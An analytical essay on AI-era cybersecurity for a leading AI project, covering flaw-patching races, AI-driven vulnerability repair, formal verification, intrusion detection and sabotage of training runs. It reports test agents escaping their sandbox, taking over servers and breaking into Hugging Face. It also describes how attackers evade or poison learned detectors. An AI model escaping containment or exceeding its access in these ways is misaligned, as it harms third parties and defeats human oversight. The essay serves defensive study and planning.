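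Attackers, on the other hand, choose whom to strike, when, and what to damage, and they can keep trying until one attempt works. Defenders also have to keep their systems running. They can't restart machines whenever they like, and a bad update can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Large organizations may also need several people's approval before they change anything. Defenders don't always know their own networks better than attackers do, either. Rob Joyce said, when he led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, that the team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it.

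A state that wants to sabotage the leading AI project has less freedom than most attackers to choose its target and timing. A criminal gang can pick whichever hospital has the worst defenses, but the rival state has to get into one particular project before it is hardened. Lohn makes a similar point about cyberattacks that must coincide with an invasion. An attack that takes weeks of hidden access also has to escape detection the whole time.

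According to Lohn, common wisdom holds that the best attackers can get into any target given enough time. That would imply that expert-level AI attackers will often beat expert-level AI defenders. But this reasoning assumes that there are always more flaws to find, and defenders using AI on a large scale might fix most of them. They might also rebuild some systems to be provably secure, then concentrate on the few remaining routes of attack.

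### A simple model of the race

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the speed of fixes. Suppose an attacker finds a given flaw at a constant rate *a* per month and a defender finds it at rate *d*. Once the defender finds it, a fix takes *P* months to reach the machines that matter.

The attacker fails only if two things happen. The defender has to find the flaw first, which has a probability of d/(a + d). (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, use the same expression.) The attacker then has to miss the flaw during the patch delay as well, which has a probability of e^(−aP). Multiplying the two gives the attacker's chance of failure, so the share of flaws that the attacker finds while they are still open is:

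q = 1 − (d/(a + d)) × e^(−aP)

| Attacker's rate (a) | Defender's rate (d) | Patch delay (P) | Share the attacker finds in time (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 weeks | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 months | 73% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 weeks | 18% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 178 days | 72% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 weeks | 82% |

At a rate of 0.2, finding a given flaw takes five months on average. Searching ten times faster than the attacker helps a defender a lot if fixes arrive within two weeks, but hardly at all if they take 178 days, as in the fourth row. That is the average time between minor updates for industrial control systems, such as those that run power and cooling, according to a RAND report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons. For mobile phones, the average is 20 days.

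For software that the public also uses, the formula probably understates the attacker's chances. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, note that turning a patch into an exploit now takes hours, down from days or weeks.

A faster defender also gives the attacker less time to use the flaws it finds. With two-week fixes and both sides searching at a rate of 0.2, a flaw that the attacker finds before it is fixed stays open for another five months on average. If the defender's rate is 2, that drops to about 19 days. In RAND's 2017 data, the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, so many of these flaws would be fixed before the attacker had a working exploit. AI can shorten that work too, but a rival that wants to be able to attack at any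 moment has to keep replacing the exploits it loses, which costs more when the leader fixes flaws faster. The RAND report on cyber weapons estimated that keeping at least five exploits working would cost one program $125–375 million over five years.

Even so, an attacker doesn't need many flaws. If a project has 20 independent flaws and the attacker has an 18% chance of finding each one in time, the attacker has a 98% chance of finding at least one. To cut that chance to 10% through speed alone, the defender would have to find every flaw the moment it appeared and have the fix running everywhere within about 19 hours.

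It is more practical to start with fewer flaws. If the leader removes 18 of the 20 before the software goes into use, the attacker's chance falls from 98% to 32%. Being able to check code before release is so valuable because the attacker never gets to compete for flaws the defender has already removed.

The defender can also make the attacker chain several flaws together. Suppose the same 20 flaws are spread across four layers of defense, five in each, and the attacker has to get through all four. The attacker's chance of success is then only about 15%. With eight such layers, the number that RAND requires for SL5, it would be about 2%. The real chance would be lower, since the attacker needs all of its flaws to be open at the same time. But this works only if the layers are independent. If they all run the same operating system, one flaw may get the attacker through several of them.

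### When AI speeds up both sides

Several papers from 2026 model attackers and defenders who both use AI, with different results. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), making both sides four times faster leaves the typical number of open flaws unchanged. In an example by Cosandal and colleagues, doubling both sides' capabilities turns a manageable risk into an unlimited one.

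The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about which steps AI doesn't speed up. The formula above can produce either result. If both sides find flaws ten times faster but fixes still take two weeks, the attacker's share rises from 55% to 82% (last row of the table). If fixes also arrive ten times faster, the share stays at 55%.

In Cosandal and colleagues' model, each unpatched flaw attracts a growing number of attackers. In their example, attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times before defenders patch it. When AI doubles the rate at which attackers join but not the rate at which they leave, their number grows almost four times as fast, while defenders find flaws only twice as fast. A few flaws that go unfixed for a long time then attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits has no upper limit. The model plausibly describes criminals who copy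 one another, but it fits a state saboteur less well because a state would want to keep its exploits secret.

The model in *The Oracle's Gambit* is closer to a contest between two states. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch, however good the AI is. To estimate how likely each step is to succeed in a given week, Landolt and colleagues had an AI model play a panel of five security experts, so the figures are informed guesses. By these estimates, with GPT-4o an attacker would take about 39 weeks on average to build an exploit, and a defender would take about 35 weeks to release a patch. With the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker would finish first, taking about 7 weeks to the defender's 10. In the full model, attacks become about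 a quarter more frequent when both sides switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, though giving defenders the newest AI first can prevent this.

Faster discovery can even hurt a defender that can't keep up with the repairs. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems and found that once flaws were discovered faster than staff could fix them, the backlog and the risk both grew quickly. An overloaded team also gets worse at deciding which flaws are urgent. Pesoli and Errico think this problem is especially acute in open-source software (*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 2026). AI can send maintainers reports at machine speed, but it doesn't automatically give them more money or time to check the reports and release fixes.

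Attackers have slow steps too. Lohn points out that if any part of a cyberattack remains slow, the whole attack remains slow. A saboteur may have to learn how an unfamiliar data center works, get a government's permission to go ahead, or wait for an employee to make a mistake. The side with fewer steps that AI can't speed up will probably benefit more. A leading AI project has some control over this, because it can automate its testing and approvals in advance.

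### The short run and the long run

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They found that defenders were using AI to detect threats, but were not yet widely using it to sort through flaws and fix them. They think AI could eventually help defenders more, but only with a coordinated effort that includes designing software to be secure from the start and giving defenders early access to new models.

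Garfinkel and Dafoe also expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later, other things being equal, but are less sure about the short run. If AI leads both sides to the same flaws, that could offset the attackers' early gains. In the long run, they think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems, and do so faster than new ones appear. Lohn doesn't predict an overall winner, because AI strengthens some of each side's advantages and weakens others.

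Attackers will probably gain first, because existing software contains years of accumulated flaws and a much better AI model can find many of them at once. Attackers can start exploiting these flaws immediately, while defenders need time to fix them all. Once defenders have done so, attackers have to rely mostly on new flaws, which defenders can look for before the software goes into use.

Defenders may not have to wait long to benefit from AI. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that after a group of large American companies got early access to Mythos Preview, their security flaws were about 70% less likely, relative to those of Chinese firms, to be already under attack when they became public. But these companies had a better model than most attackers did, so the result doesn't show what happens when both sides have the same one.

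A leading AI project could reach the later stage before most other organizations, because it has the newest model first and doesn't have to wait for millions of users to install an update. But a rival can attack whichever part of the project is furthest behind.

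## How much of a project's software can AI now harden?

AI can now find software flaws faster than most organizations can fix them, and it can write many of the fixes too. How much safer this makes a program depends largely on who owns it. Companies have fixed thousands of flaws in their own code within weeks, while maintainers of open-source software have fixed only a small share of the flaws AI has reported to them. But no AI company has shown that it has removed nearly all the serious flaws from its own systems, which is roughly what the closing-window argument requires.

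### From finding a flaw to fixing it

To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, decide how urgent it is, write a fix, test the fix and get it running on every affected machine.

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems that had to work without human help to find and patch flaws the organizers had planted in open-source programs. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws in 63 challenges and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA reports this as success rates of 86% for finding flaws and 68% for patching them, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The slides for DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* count 70 planted flaws, which lowers the rates for the final to 77% and 61%. The average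 patch took 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C, the language most operating systems are written in. The contest went no further than tested patches, so it didn't measure how well AI could get fixes running on real machines.

The best public account of an AI company repairing its own systems is OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*. More than 250 people took part in an emergency effort that used the company's newest cybersecurity models and covered over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI is now turning the effort into a permanent operation in which AI agents do most of the routine work.

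Since DARPA's contest, AI has improved the most at finding flaws. Mozilla first searched its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and fixed 22 security flaws as a result. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, according to a Mozilla post quoted in security expert Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release. Its technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

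The 271 fixes show that the new model was far better at finding flaws, but they don't show how many are left. Six months later, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described how a better, unreleased model had found ways to attack Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, even though engineers have studied these programs for many years. A leader therefore has to search its software again each time a better model arrives, preferably before a rival has one as good.

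An AI can easily confirm a flaw that crashes a program by triggering the crash. It is harder to confirm a logic bug, where the program keeps running but breaks a rule its designers had in mind, for example by letting one customer read another's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Confirming one requires knowing what the program was supposed to do, and often nobody has written that down.

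OpenAI's agents tried to confirm each suspected flaw by reproducing it in a running copy of the software. They reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and only 0.81% of those turned out to be false alarms. Some of the other tests failed because the copy lacked a component or had different settings from the real system, and engineers had to separate these cases from the false alarms. Another 37% of findings were duplicates.

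AI is less reliable at judging how urgent a flaw is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that outside experts checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. At OpenAI, the agents' first severity ratings were too broad and changed with the wording of their instructions, so people had to correct the rating system and check samples. When engineers respond to overrated flaws, they have less time to fix the serious ones.

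Writing fixes no longer needs many people, at least at OpenAI, where the company's Codex agents wrote all of the patches. The agents also tested each patch on a running copy of the software to check that it closed the flaw and broke nothing else. Engineers later had to undo 0.53% of the fixes. That rate is low, but it includes only the failures that someone noticed, and a patch that only partly closes a flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits what remains.

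Deploying fixes still depends heavily on people. OpenAI found that some fixes had reached its code but not all the machines that ran it, so the company now checks the machines as well. People also review any change with serious consequences. This review is sensible, because a bad update to a training cluster could cause the same kind of damage as sabotage, but it means deployment doesn't speed up as much as the earlier steps.

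### What happened to the flaws AI reported

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to its Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws. They found more than ten thousand serious ones in the first month or so. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers then had to fix the flaws it found.

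By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably made fixes without announcing them, and many had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

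More than five months later, the 90-day period had ended for the early reports, but most flaws were still open. For flaws of every severity, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest ones:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
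| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Many more reports could follow. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside experts had checked only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those.

The security company VulnCheck judges the results more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes. This lower number of fixes comes from a separate Anthropic ledger, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the 37,966 findings to anyone. But even with the higher number of fixes, about seven in eight reported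 flaws had no known patch.

Some of those flaws may never need a patch. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even in code that attackers can't normally reach, and it sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check. So the share of flaws patched probably understates the share of dangerous flaws fixed, although nobody can say by how much.

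OpenAI's program for defenders, Daybreak, tries to reduce the work for maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) announced that security engineers would review AI findings before maintainers saw them and help write the patches. By August, the program covered 41 projects and had identified 858 issues. OpenAI and its partners had written 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143, which is more than half of the patches but covers only 17% of the issues. If maintainers keep accepting patches at this rate, sending them a tested patch will help much more than sending them another report.

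Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that searches a company's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the faster pace mostly to ownership, because these companies don't have to wait for a volunteer to accept a fix. The comparison is loose, since the 2,100 figure covers many companies and doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

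Ownership and money aren't always enough, though. Microsoft owns its code and employs thousands of engineers, but ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that the company struggled to keep up with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Microsoft also has to make sure its fixes don't break a vast number of customers' computers. An AI project that runs its software only on its own machines has far fewer configurations to test.

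Totals like Anthropic's 18,000 measure how much work a company has done but not how much remains. To estimate that, the company would have to search the repaired systems again with a stronger model and count the serious flaws it finds. If the number falls sharply from one model to the next, the project is probably nearing the point where its rivals run out of flaws to use. If each new model finds as many as the last, that point is still far off.

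### Proving that a program is safe

Even the best search can miss something. Formal verification avoids this by using a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. For example, a proof might show that no input can make the program write outside its own part of the computer's memory, an error attackers often use to take control.

Such proofs used to take too much work for nearly everyone. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that pace, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and a leading AI company may have billions of lines.

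Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why AI suits this work unusually well. A language model often makes mistakes, but a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so the model can keep trying until one passes. People only have to check that the statement being proved is the right one, without having to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that programmers use to build larger programs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it unusual inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned these tests into proofs. While a normal test tries one input at a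 time, Claude had to prove that the program would finish without crashing or misusing memory on every input up to a set size.

That size was 64 megabytes, and the proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Testing could not cover every possible 64-megabyte file, because the number of such files has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that it also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the earlier tests had missed. A proof can't succeed while the program has a flaw that violates the property being proved.

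The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the progress. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program won't fail in certain ways. A library that never crashed but always gave the wrong answer would pass. At least one of Claude's proofs is closer to seL4's, showing that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

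A proof is also limited by its specification, the statement of what the program must do. Suppose engineers prove that only someone with an administrator's approval can delete a saved copy of a model. If they forgot to require approval for overwriting the copy, an attacker can destroy it that way and the proof will still hold. AI can suggest missing requirements, but people still have to decide what the project needs to protect.

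The software around a verified program can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified compression program that found a memory error in the runtime, the unverified software the program needed to run. The proof was correct, but an attacker could have exploited the runtime, which the proof didn't cover. Claude's proofs likewise assume a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few data centers use. A project with other processors would need new proofs for the versions it runs.

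A proof about software doesn't guarantee that the chips work as their makers intended. It also doesn't stop someone with a stolen password, because even a perfectly verified program will run commands from anyone who logs in as its administrator.

A project would therefore gain most by verifying a few small programs that everything else depends on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. In an AI project, good candidates would include the program that checks who is logging in and the one that controls access to the weights. An attacker who found a flaw in another program would still have to get past the verified ones.

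Rewriting such programs may be easier than verifying the old ones. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a formal description of a system can be correct yet very hard to prove anything about, especially if an AI wrote it without planning for the proof. A near-AGI system could write the program and its proof together, then redo both whenever the engineers wanted a change.

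### What a single project can do

A well-funded AI project can choose to use less software, which most software makers can't do. A company that sells an operating system has to keep old features because some customers need them, but an AI project can delete any feature its own staff can do without, which also removes that feature's flaws.

AI can help find code that attackers can reach unnecessarily, so that developers can remove it. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for such code. Claude listed more than 17,000 settings and flagged 493 issues. All eleven projects that require a login had code that a stranger could reach before logging in. In 94 cases, a combination of settings silently switched off a security control. One pair of settings had made it possible for 21 years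 to turn off a check on users' identities by accident. Commenting on the work, the researcher Halvar Flake called attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works".

This approach also protects against flaws nobody has found, including those only a rival's better model could find. It is limited because researchers need access to their data, their code and the chips. But a project that needs a tenth of the features of a public product can probably remove a large share of the ways an attacker could get in.

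A project can also install a fix as soon as it is ready, and it can repair its own copy of an open-source program without waiting for the maintainers. It can't do this with proprietary software or with equipment that runs proprietary code. With enough automation, the patch delay could fall from weeks to hours, which matters a great deal when the attacker searches for flaws as fast as the defender.

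But the project keeps adding flaws, because researchers write new training code every day, often for experiments they will soon discard, and AI agents write much more. An old flaw can also return when someone copies or restores an earlier version. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec 2026) reports that Anthropic has updated the tool to scan code repeatedly and flag these returning flaws. A project would have to scan every change this way before it reached the main cluster.

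The most stable parts of the project are therefore the easiest to harden. The login system and the storage for finished weights change slowly, so engineers can search them thoroughly for flaws, remove unnecessary code and perhaps verify them. Experimental code changes too fast for that, but the project can isolate each experiment so that an intruder who breaks into one can't reach the others or the saved models.

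### The cost to research

All this work takes people and computing power that the project could use for research. OpenAI told its staff that the security effort took precedence over everything except critical business operations. The effort brought in people from research as well as security, and they presumably did less research while it lasted.

Security can also stop some work completely. After Claude models caused security incidents during tests in 2026, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense in its test environments. It has since begun to block outgoing internet traffic by default on its computing clusters and to retire old services, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after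 recent cyber incidents*. Restrictions like these slow work slightly every day, because researchers who used to download a tool in a minute may now have to ask for permission.

As AI takes over the engineering, the work is limited less by people and more by computing power. Suppose a project gives 5% of its computing power to security for a year. If its progress is proportional to the computing power left for research, it loses about 18 days. A leader six months ahead can easily absorb that delay. A leader only three weeks ahead would lose most of its lead, so it may put off the work even though a close rival is watching it. A wide lead therefore gives the leader more time to harden its software and makes the delay matter less.

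The leader might also regain some of the lost time. A project that can restore a damaged cluster quickly will lose less to ordinary accidents, and one that tests every change may waste fewer training runs on faulty code. Nobody has measured these savings, but they probably make the true cost lower than the computing bill.

### A hardened project in an unhardened country

Most of the published numbers on AI and software repair come from efforts to protect everyone. Glasswing and Daybreak have to reach thousands of maintainers, and each fix then has to reach the software's users. OpenAI announced that it had committed $1 billion in subsidized access to Daybreak over six months for users such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of these organizations have few security staff and old equipment, so hardening their systems will probably take years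 even if the AI is free.

A leading AI project doesn't have to wait for open-source maintainers to make repairs. It can choose its software, direct its own engineers and check every machine it owns. Slow repairs in open-source projects are therefore weak evidence that an AI project will stay vulnerable. But even if the project repairs its own software quickly, its power company may still be vulnerable.

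## Can AI detect intruders and tampering in time?

Even after a project fixes most of its software, some flaws will remain, and an intruder with a stolen password can get in without exploiting any of them. The defenders then have to notice the intruder in time to prevent serious damage. AI can cut the time it takes to investigate an intrusion from days to hours. It is less clear whether AI can catch a patient saboteur who makes small changes to a training run, because training runs so often go wrong without sabotage.

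### Finding ten events in a billion

Older security tools look for traces of known attacks, so they often miss a state's new ones. Anomaly detection looks for unusual behavior. Software first records network activity, such as logins and file transfers, for some weeks and learns what is normal for each person and machine. It then scores every new event by how far it departs from that pattern. If a researcher who usually copies two gigabytes a day copies 800 at three in the morning, the event gets a high score. Any score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. An analyst investigates, and if the attack is real, the defenders may lock the account or disconnect the machine.

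The difficulty is that malicious events are so rare. Suppose a project records a billion events a day, and ten of them are an intruder's. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm for only one harmless event in a million. That still makes about 1,000 false alarms a day:

share of alarms that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each alarm, the project needs more than 30 full-time analysts, and they spend 99% of their time on false alarms. Security teams can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but then they miss less conspicuous intruders.

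An AI can investigate every alarm. Suppose it correctly dismisses 99% of the false ones and recognizes 95% of the real ones. People then see about 20 alarms a day, and roughly half are real. The project could lower its threshold for raising an alarm and accept ten times as many false alarms, since the AI would pass on only about 100 of them a day.

The AI will also dismiss some real alarms. Random mistakes would hardly matter, because if an intruder set off ten alarms, the AI would almost never dismiss all ten. But an intruder who makes a theft look like a routine backup may fool the same AI every time.

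AI can also combine signals that mean little separately. Suppose five oddities each occur on a machine in one hour out of a hundred. If they are unrelated, all five will coincide only once in ten billion hours. But a software update could cause all five at once, so the AI has to know what the project's engineers are doing.

### The response at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, helped write a post-mortem of the incident. He says the agents' early probes were each too weak to trigger escalation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped connect such signals and reveal the intrusion.

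The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that these models came from Anthropic. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Running it on its own computers also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

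Other defenders have had the same trouble. A security specialist named Krell told SC Media that newer models increasingly refuse to analyze attack code, and that this was a reason to keep using the older Opus 4.6. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine evidence during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A leading AI project can avoid the problem by running its own model without the safeguards that cause these refusals. Its power company and other suppliers can't, unless the developer gives them special access. American suppliers that fear Chinese sabotage may not want to depend on a Chinese model either.

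### How long detection took

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level control across several clusters, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Their activity ended on July 13. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

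OpenAI took longer to stop its own agents. On June 26, agents in a test took over an internal server that supplied software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the server offline only on July 5, after it crashed and another alarm led staff to discover the takeover. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. An alarm on July 19 led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests within about a day.

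In the June case, the detector flagged the activity within a day, but staff took eight more days to respond. They had an innocent explanation for it, since a cybersecurity test is supposed to look like an attack. An AI project runs many such tests, so a real attack could be mistaken for a test more easily there than at a bank.

OpenAI later ran records from the incident through the system it uses to review its commercial agents' actions. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. How much that would have helped depends on how many harmless actions it would also have flagged and whether anyone would have acted on the warnings.

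Both companies also faced an intruder that left unusually many traces. Forlini reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed. Each failure gave the defenders another chance to notice the attack. A state team that already had a working password could take far fewer actions and leave far fewer traces.

Faster analysis speeds up some parts of the response more than others. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that checking alarms and coordinating a response across several teams are harder to speed up than an attack. A project could reduce this delay by deciding beforehand who may shut down which systems.

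### Telling sabotage from bad luck in a training run

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the unpredictability of training to hide quiet sabotage, while Abecassis, in the essay for MIRI, thinks engineers would plausibly notice it well before the run ends. Settling this would require knowing whether harmful tampering shows up in the numbers engineers watch, and whether they still have a clean copy when it does.

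Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on faulty hardware. A defective chip sometimes produces a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. A saboteur who secretly altered calculations would cause similar symptoms.

Ordinary training fails often enough that sabotage could pass for a routine fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 38,236 failures with a clear cause and 5,948 without one over three months at the Chinese technology company. One job on 1,000 chips ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days, partly because engineers kept stopping it to make changes. But the company has become so practiced at recovering that a saboteur who only caused crashes would achieve little. It can save a copy of the model at every training step while slowing the run by less than 0.9%, and a three-month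 job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

Quiet corruption is harder to notice because it may not show up in the loss, the error score that engineers watch during training. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical models on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones. The loss stayed nearly the same while the weights drifted apart. When the researchers trained an existing model further for specific tasks, one faulty machine produced a model that got every question in a test wrong, but most of the other faulty machines produced models that did about as well as those from healthy machines. A saboteur, unlike a faulty chip, could choose changes that damage one important ability without affecting the loss.

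Engineers can do better by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. This used to be difficult because thousands of chips may add up their numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits. But Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SDCs in the Wild* that training can be made exactly repeatable with almost no loss of speed. Engineers can then give two groups of machines the same data, and any difference in the results points to a fault. ByteDance has used this method to deal with 40 incidents, and training usually resumes within an hour of isolating the fault. The standard hardware tests had missed more than 60% of the defective chips.

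*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a system that continuously checks for silent corruption in training calculations. A quick test flags suspicious calculations, and the system confirms the errors when chips would otherwise be idle. This makes a sensitive detector practical, as would an AI that investigated every alarm. Over 35 million chip-hours, the system found 18 cases of silent corruption, most of which had escaped the usual alarms, and it slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, a project with 100,000 chips would have a case about every 19 hours even without sabotage, so finding one would be weak evidence of an attack.

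Repeating a computation exactly on a second group of machines removes some of the cover that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because engineers can check whether the machines followed the program. But if a saboteur has changed the training code or poisoned the data, both groups will produce the same faulty result and the check will pass. The project can catch changed code by comparing it with an approved version. Poisoned data is harder to catch, because it may already have been harmful when the project received it.

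*SENTINEL* (2026) describes checks against deliberate tampering when training is spread across many separately owned machines. It reports that these checks stopped attackers who were trying to make training fail, in tests where 37.5% of the machines at each stage were malicious. That is encouraging, but a state saboteur would probably prefer to make the model slightly worse than it should be, because outright failure is easy to notice.

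### How far back to go

If engineers notice corruption quickly, they lose little work by going back to an earlier copy of the model. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, watched for harmful updates and repeated the latest step when they found one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. In *TrainSDC* (2026), a similar protection kept training on course under corruption so heavy that an unprotected run failed.

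Recovery takes more computing when a fault rarely has visible effects. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault with a one in 10,000 chance per step of visibly affecting the loss would spoil ten or more saved copies before anyone noticed. Repeating the lost training would add only about 1.5% to the cost of the run, but finding the faulty chip with the older method of rerunning the software would take nearly three times as much computing as the whole run. Abecassis therefore seems right that a project can recover most of its progress, provided that its engineers can tell when the trouble began and have kept a copy from before then. A saboteur may do more damage by making it unclear when the trouble began than by spoiling the model.

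A blind trial would be the best test. A project could train a series of small models, let a separate team secretly tamper with some of them, and record how often the engineers noticed, how long they took and how often they suspected an untouched run. The engineers would probably miss tampering whose effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs, but such a small effect wouldn't delay the project much. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case when the project is trying a new training method, because nobody knows how good the model ought to be, or when the tampering damages a narrow ability that nobody tests.

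### How an attacker can adapt

A detector that learns from data has its own weaknesses. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues in a study of machine learning in cyber defense that engineers can't simply patch these weaknesses as they would an ordinary flaw. Retraining a detector to resist one kind of deception can leave it open to another. An attacker may need to study the detector closely to find a deception that works reliably, which gives the attacker a reason to break in long before any attack. The attacker might also corrupt the data the detector learns from.

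Early access also helps an intruder because detection software that learns what is normal while the intruder is active will treat the intruder's behavior as normal. A rival that broke in years ago may therefore be harder to detect than one that arrives after the leader has installed better monitoring. The leader can respond by training its detector on records from newly rebuilt machines, and by replacing the detector often enough that a stolen copy soon becomes useless for practicing evasion.

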